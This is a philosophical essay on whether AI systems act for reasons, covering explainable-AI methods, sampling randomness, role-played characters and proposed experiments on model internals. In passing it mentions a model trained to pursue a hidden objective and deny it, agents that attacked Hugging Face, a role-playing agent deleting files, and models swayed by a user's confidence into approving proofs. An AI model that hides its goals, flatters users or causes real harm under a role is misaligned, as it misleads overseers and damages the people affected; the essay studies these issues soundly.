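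Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call this a rationalisation. The simple model built for Steve wouldn't fit another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line that matches a curve near one point won't match it everywhere. If the original score is 8n − n², where n is the number of credit cards a person has, then Steve, with two cards, and Stacey, with six, both score 12. The curve's slope is 4 points per card at two cards and −4 at six, so LIME would count an extra card in Steve's favour and against Stacey.

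Both explanations can be true despite this variation, since a human lender might also count a second credit card in an applicant's favor and a seventh against them. A more serious problem is that the simple model is a different model from the original, and the two could agree about people like Steve but reach their results in different ways.

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* applies Dennett's intentional stance to classifiers. He argues that we can usually assess a decision if its explanation has roughly the structure of beliefs and desires and lets us predict the system's results much better than chance. One of his examples is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its training photographs of wolves had snow in them. On this account, the network "believed" that snow indicates a wolf, "saw" snow, and concluded that the animal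 was a wolf. We can tell that this was a bad reason without examining the network's weights.

Zerilli thinks that something plays the role of beliefs and desires when we interpret classifiers, but not that classifiers literally have them. The "desires" have very little content. A tool that assesses prisoners for parole has the goal of assigning risk scores, which comes close to saying that its goal is to do what it does. Zerilli accepts this but thinks it harmless, because such tools have no ulterior motives. A parole officer who secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release may ignore what he believes about the risk, whereas Zerilli thinks the tool will always act on its "beliefs".

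An explanation can pass Zerilli's test of prediction and still give the wrong answer to Davidson's challenge, as another of his examples shows. A parole tool might use prisoners' ages and criminal records but not their race. If race correlates with the other two, an explanation that cites race could still predict the tool's scores accurately. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but valuable. Yet the tool can't have based its scores on race directly, because race wasn't among its inputs.

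In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. Their starting point is that people rely on these systems because the systems serve them so well. One could develop such a view by defining motivating reasons by their function, so that information is a system's motivating reason if it plays the right role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. This definition is stricter than Zerilli's test because the information must actually have contributed to the output.

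A hiring example from the debate shows why it matters what role a piece of information plays in a decision. Herbert, a human resources manager, puts April among his top three candidates, but the company's hiring system ranks her lower. Both have the information that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, so neither gives her credit for Yale. The system also counts the bribe against her as a sign of bad character, while Herbert counts it in her favor because a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company. If the system only reports that it would have recommended April without the bribe, Herbert can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or just cancelled the credit for Yale.

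An intervention could separate these roles. A researcher would suppress the state that represents Yale, then compare April's score with and without the state that represents the bribe. Suppressing that second state would make no difference if the bribe only cancelled the credit for Yale, but would raise her score if the bribe also counted against her.

### Taking something to be a reason

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against Zerilli and Baum that neither of the two main families of theories about motivating reasons fits AI systems. The first family explains these reasons by an agent's causal or dispositional states. Graff finds it unclear how such states in a black-box model could provide the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve. The man who hoovers his flat takes the dirty floor to *count in favour* of hoovering, but there is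 no obvious sense in which the wolf classifier, which responds to snow, takes snow to count in favour of anything.

According to the second family of theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should then be able to say why the consideration mattered to the decision-maker, who must have recognisable concerns. A parole officer who considers a prisoner's record might be concerned about public safety. For the parole tool, we can only say that similar records were associated with reoffending in its training data. Graff concludes that methods like LIME provide causal explanations at best, and that calling their results reasons could lead users to rely on them too much.

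Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, grants that a robot's programming and surroundings provide reasons why it behaves as it does. He asks whether a robot can also act on considerations, which would require it to regard them as favouring what it does.

Graff's objection seems right for classifiers. If a system's only goal is to do what it does, that goal doesn't explain why any consideration would matter to it. The functional definition doesn't solve this problem, because a spreadsheet formula could give April credit for Yale unless there was a bribe, and few people would say the spreadsheet had a reason for its total.

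It is harder to deny that language-model agents have reasons. An agent that writes software may state a goal, explain why a failed test matters for it, and drop a plan when somebody shows that the plan won't help. It can at least answer the further questions that Graff has in mind. But such a system can also have something like an ulterior motive, as with the model that Marks and colleagues trained to pursue a hidden objective and deny it. Zerilli's assurance that a system will act on its beliefs about its task therefore doesn't apply to these agents. The abilities that suggest an agent has reasons also make it riskier to infer those reasons from its behaviour.

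A model that takes something to be a reason should be ready to stop counting it on learning that it is irrelevant. That readiness would be a better sign than a fluent answer about what matters, which a model could give without taking anything to be a reason. If a user's confidence makes a model more likely to approve proofs, a researcher could add a note to the message saying that the user tossed a coin to decide whether to sound confident. The tone would then indicate neither that the proof is sound nor that the user hopes for approval, so a model that had taken it into account in either way should now ignore it. By contrast, an examiner's tiredness goes on affecting her marks even if somebody tells her that it is irrelevant. The researcher would also have to add the note to neutral messages, in case the note itself had some effect.

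If the tone lost its influence, that would be evidence of something that functions like the attitude Graff requires. Continued influence would be weaker evidence against it, because people also find it hard to disregard things they know to be irrelevant.

Someone might still object that a system has no *concerns* unless things matter to it, and that nothing can matter to a system without feelings. In *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum* (2025), Baum, a philosopher and computer scientist, includes empathy and sentience among the most important human capabilities. If concerns require sentience, researchers could trace every cause of a model's reply and still not know whether the model had a reason for it. But reason explanations don't usually mention feelings. If an accountant filed a tax return early because her office closes on Friday, we can understand her reason without asking what she felt.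 The objector will reply that things still matter to her. Experiments on activations can't settle that disagreement, but they can show whether a consideration has the same role in a model as it has in the accountant.

### Is a justification enough?

Babic and colleagues respond differently to the weaknesses of explainable AI. They argue that methods like LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative reasons at most, so we should ask whether good reasons support a decision instead of what moved the system to make it. An appeals judge, for example, looks for errors in a trial judge's decision and checks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. We also trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works.

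They add that understanding a system may even reduce trust in it. For example, a procedure for allocating donated organs could be transparent and otherwise fair, but slightly lower a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the procedure would trust it less.

This approach works well when the main question is whether a system distributes benefits and harms acceptably, but less well when we want to know what the system will do next. If a proof is valid, a model's approval of it is justified whether the model responded to the proof's validity or to the user's confidence. But only a model that responds to validity will help with the next proof. April may also want more than a justification. Even if the company had adequate grounds to reject her, she could reasonably ask whether the system ranked her low because she is a Black woman. Kolarova and Schmude (2025),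 in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, note that people in April's position ask both how a system produced an outcome and why the outcome is right.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is more pessimistic about the first kind of question. People often want explanations of automated decisions because they want reasons, and Taylor thinks it may be impossible to get reasons from automated systems. Taylor holds that asking for reasons means treating the source of a decision as a rational being. In a post about the paper, Stephen Downes remarks that AI systems don't work like that, but that humans don't either.

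### Living up to a stated reason

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could explain the ban with scans of its members' brains at important moments before the vote, but it is much more useful to say that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities. If we accept such an explanation from a council, it seems unfair to demand more from a network that does similar work.

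Psychologists have found that people can be confidently wrong about what influenced them. Even so, explanations from people and machines may not be equally informative. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters argues that after people give a reason, they tend to adjust how they think and act to match it.

An examiner might say that she marked an essay down because it cited no sources, when the real cause was its untidy handwriting. Giving that explanation will probably make her look for sources in the next essay, so it may well become true of her later marking. In the systems that Peters discusses, explaining a decision doesn't change later ones. LIME can report that Steve's low income counted against him, but the report doesn't alter the lending model. Users who are accustomed to human explanations may wrongly expect the system to follow its stated reasons in later decisions.

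In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) points out that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, and that it can still be rational to trust these scientists. Self-regulation may partly explain why, since it can make people's behavior more predictable without giving them better insight into their past decisions.

Chatbots fall between these cases. A model's explanation becomes part of the text from which it computes its later replies, so a stated reason could influence what it does for the rest of the conversation. To test this, a researcher could ask a model why it approved a proof, then send it flawed proofs written in a confident tone. In comparison conversations, she would replace the question with a remark that only validity matters. If the model says it went by validity and then objects to more of the flawed proofs than in the comparison conversations,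 giving the reason seems to have had an effect beyond that of mentioning validity.

But this influence normally ends with the conversation. Giving an explanation doesn't change the model's weights, so it won't affect later conversations unless developers store the exchange or use it for further training. By contrast, a person who tells one colleague what she looks for in an essay may remember it when she talks to another.

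In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad considers a more demanding standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments. She can lose her entitlement to them if they turn out to be incompatible, and she is bound by how she repairs or withdraws what she said. Muhammad asks whether a language model that explains itself does any of this or produces only "reason-shaped prose". A model can correct a contradiction when a user points it out, but it is much less clear what would bind it to the correction in its next conversation.

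A model's lack of lasting self-regulation makes it harder to learn its reasons from what it says, but doesn't rule out attributing reasons to it. The examiner's later consistency didn't make her first explanation true, and a person who never explains herself to anyone can still act for reasons.

### Many runs of the same weights

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once in separate conversations, and some may approve a proof while others reject it. We may therefore have to ask which copy had a given reason. This question doesn't arise for a person, who normally has one body, one memory and one course of action.

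It makes most sense to attribute the reason for a particular reply to the run that produced it. The activations in one run don't affect those in another unless the runs exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Without such messages, if one run represents a proof as valid, that can't explain why another run approves it. A lasting goal, such as assessing proofs truthfully, would belong to the weights that all the runs share. Human reasons can also involve both a lasting trait and a particular event. An explanation of a referee's report might mention both her decades of honesty and the moment she noticed a gap in the proof.

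A sentence like "Claude approved the proof because it was valid" can be about one run, about what one set of weights generally does with valid proofs, or about a product whose maker replaces the weights from time to time. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Random sampling also makes it harder to attribute reasons to a model. If a model scores "correct" 2 points above "incorrect", and we count only those two words, 1,000 runs on the same input will give about 881 approvals and 119 rejections. The activations are the same in every run until the draw, so the draw decides which runs end in rejection. This might suggest that the rejections happened for no reason.

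But the model may have detected a doubtful step in the proof, which cut the lead of "correct" over "incorrect" from 4 points to 2. With a 4-point lead, we would expect only about 18 rejections in 1,000 runs instead of 119. Detecting the doubtful step would therefore be responsible for about 101 of the 119 rejections, even though approval was still much more likely.

We can sometimes tell whether the doubt changed the outcome of a single run. Many programs sample by generating a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a program writes "incorrect" whenever this number is below the probability of that word, which is 0.119 with the doubt and 0.018 without it. If the number was 0.05, the model rejected the proof but would have approved it without the doubt. If the number was 0.01, the model would have rejected the proof either way. A researcher with a record of the number can tell which happened.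 The brain may have comparable randomness, but nobody can look up how it affected a particular choice.

The draw also affects what the model writes next, because the chosen word becomes part of its input. After writing "incorrect", the model may argue that the proof contains a mistake, while in an otherwise identical run where it wrote "correct", it may explain why every step follows. These arguments come after the verdicts, so they can't have produced them.

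In *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), Schmidt says she thinks current AI systems plausibly lack the two-way powers that people have. Someone with a two-way power can exercise it or refrain. A glass's fragility isn't such a power, because the glass can't refrain from breaking when something strikes it. Sampling gives a model more than one possible output but no control over which one occurs, so it doesn't supply a two-way power. But acting for a reason probably doesn't require one. Harry Frankfurt described people who act for their own reasons even though, unknown to them, something else would have made them do the same thing anyway. The lack of two-way powers may matter more for whether a model can be responsible for what it does.

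### Whose reason is it?

A user asks a model to play a professor who is too proud to be corrected, and in that role it rejects a valid proof. In the story, the professor's reason is wounded pride. If the model has a reason, it is presumably that the user asked it to play the part. Similarly, when an actor shouts on stage, the character may be angry, but the actor is following the script. We assume the actor is a person with her own goals outside the role.

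That assumption is less secure for a network. Its developers first trained it to continue texts by many writers, and later to reply as a helpful assistant would. The assistant might itself be a character that the network portrays, with nobody behind it who wants anything. In that case, the network could write "correct" because one of its internal states represents the *assistant's* opinion that the proof is valid, much as a novelist keeps track of what a character thinks.

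Researchers could test whether a model handles the assistant as it handles a character by first asking it to play a student who believes that a flawed proof is valid. To do this well, the model would have to represent both the flaw, which the student has missed, and the student's opinion. If the researchers found both states, they could return to ordinary conversations, in which the model replies as the assistant, and change each state separately. If the assistant's verdict on the proof depended directly on the state that represents the flaw, and not on a state for the speaker's opinion, there would be less reason to think of the assistant as a character. If the verdict depended on a state for the speaker's opinion, the model would be handling the assistant as it handles the student.

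Even that result wouldn't show that the reply had no reason behind it. Unlike a villain in a novel, an agent with access to a computer can delete someone's files while playing a villain. The aim it represents for the character would then be one cause of a real deletion, and would be just as useful for predicting what the agent will delete next if we called it fictional.

An aim that disappears when a developer removes the role from the prompt is best attributed to the character, while one that guides the network's behaviour in many roles, including ones that give it no support, is better attributed to the weights. Shkolnikov's requirement that an agent's objective be its own, and not merely its prompt's, calls for the second kind of evidence. Portrayed characters therefore make it harder to say whose reason a cause was, and they especially hinder the search for a model's lasting goals, but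 they don't prevent researchers from finding out which considerations produced a reply.

### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Zerilli treats people and neural networks as equally opaque. He borrows the scientist David Marr's idea of systems in which many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Nobody can follow such a system step by step. Zerilli accepts that a neural network is still a "mathematical glass box", because each of its operations is a definite calculation, and he places people in the same category.

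An important difference is that trained networks are much easier to experiment on than people. Researchers with access to a network's weights have a complete list of its connections and can calculate what it would have done if one of them had been weaker. They can do this long afterwards if the developer keeps the weights and gives them access. Nobody has such a list for a person's brain or a way to do the calculation. A network may still be as hard to understand as a person, but in this respect its reasons should be easier to establish.

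People have similar brains and needs, and grow up in similar ways. If I know what usually causes me to correct a mistake carefully, I have some grounds for expecting a similar cause when you do the same. A language model learned from text that people wrote, so it can produce the outward signs of a human reason whether or not it has the corresponding cause.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Someone approves a proof, and we initially think there is a 50% chance that its validity was the reason. They then explain that every step follows. Let people say this 90% of the time when validity was their reason, and 30% of the time when it wasn't. The explanation raises our estimate to

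0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

A model trained on human explanations might say the same thing 90% of the time when validity was its reason and 80% of the time when it wasn't. The estimate would then rise only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The words are the same, but they are much weaker evidence when they come from the model.

The wolf classifier shows that this problem isn't limited to words. A child who correctly sorts twenty photographs of wolves and huskies is almost certainly looking at the animals, but it would have been wrong to conclude the same about the network. Researchers discovered the role of the snow using LIME, which varies a system's inputs and doesn't examine its activations. The lack of shared biology undermines inferences that rely on a system's resemblance to us, but not experiments on inputs, which don't rely on that resemblance. Varying a proof's validity and the user's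 tone is as good a test of a network as it is of a human examiner.

Shared biology does not always help either, because being alike can lead people to accept each other's mistaken explanations. When the shoppers said they had chosen stockings for their quality, most observers would have found this plausible because they had similar ideas about why people choose stockings.

### Is it a double standard?

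The complaint that we demand too much of machines can be set out as an argument:

1. We accept reason explanations of what people do without examining their brains.
2. People and networks are equally opaque.
3. We should apply the same standard of explanation to equally opaque systems.
4. So we shouldn't demand evidence about a network's internals before accepting a reason explanation of its output.

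Step 2 is the weak one, because it is wrong in two opposite ways. What people say about their reasons is often more informative than what networks say, since people tend to live up to their words and resemble their listeners. But networks are far more open to experiment. In both cases we need adequate grounds for thinking that a consideration caused the action in the right way, but different evidence can provide them. A colleague's record, her promises and her similarity to us may be enough, as may experiments on a network's inputs. When either of two considerations would have led to the same output, researchers can't tell from those experiments which one did, so they need to look inside the network. We can't do that with the man who poisoned Charles, so we may never know whether he acted from mercy, but that is no reason to ignore such evidence about a network when we can get it.

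If careful experiments showed that a model approved a proof because it had registered that the proof was valid, it would be a double standard to reject this finding merely because nobody had explained the whole network. We attribute reasons to colleagues without having explained their whole brains. But it would also be a mistake to trust a model's account of its reasons as readily as a colleague's.

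We don't always take people's word for why they acted, either. If April accused Herbert of discrimination, he couldn't clear himself just by giving a respectable reason for rejecting her. Investigators would compare his treatment of similar candidates and read what he had written about them at the time. They could examine a hiring system the same way, and could also rerun its assessment of April with its internal representation of her race or gender suppressed.
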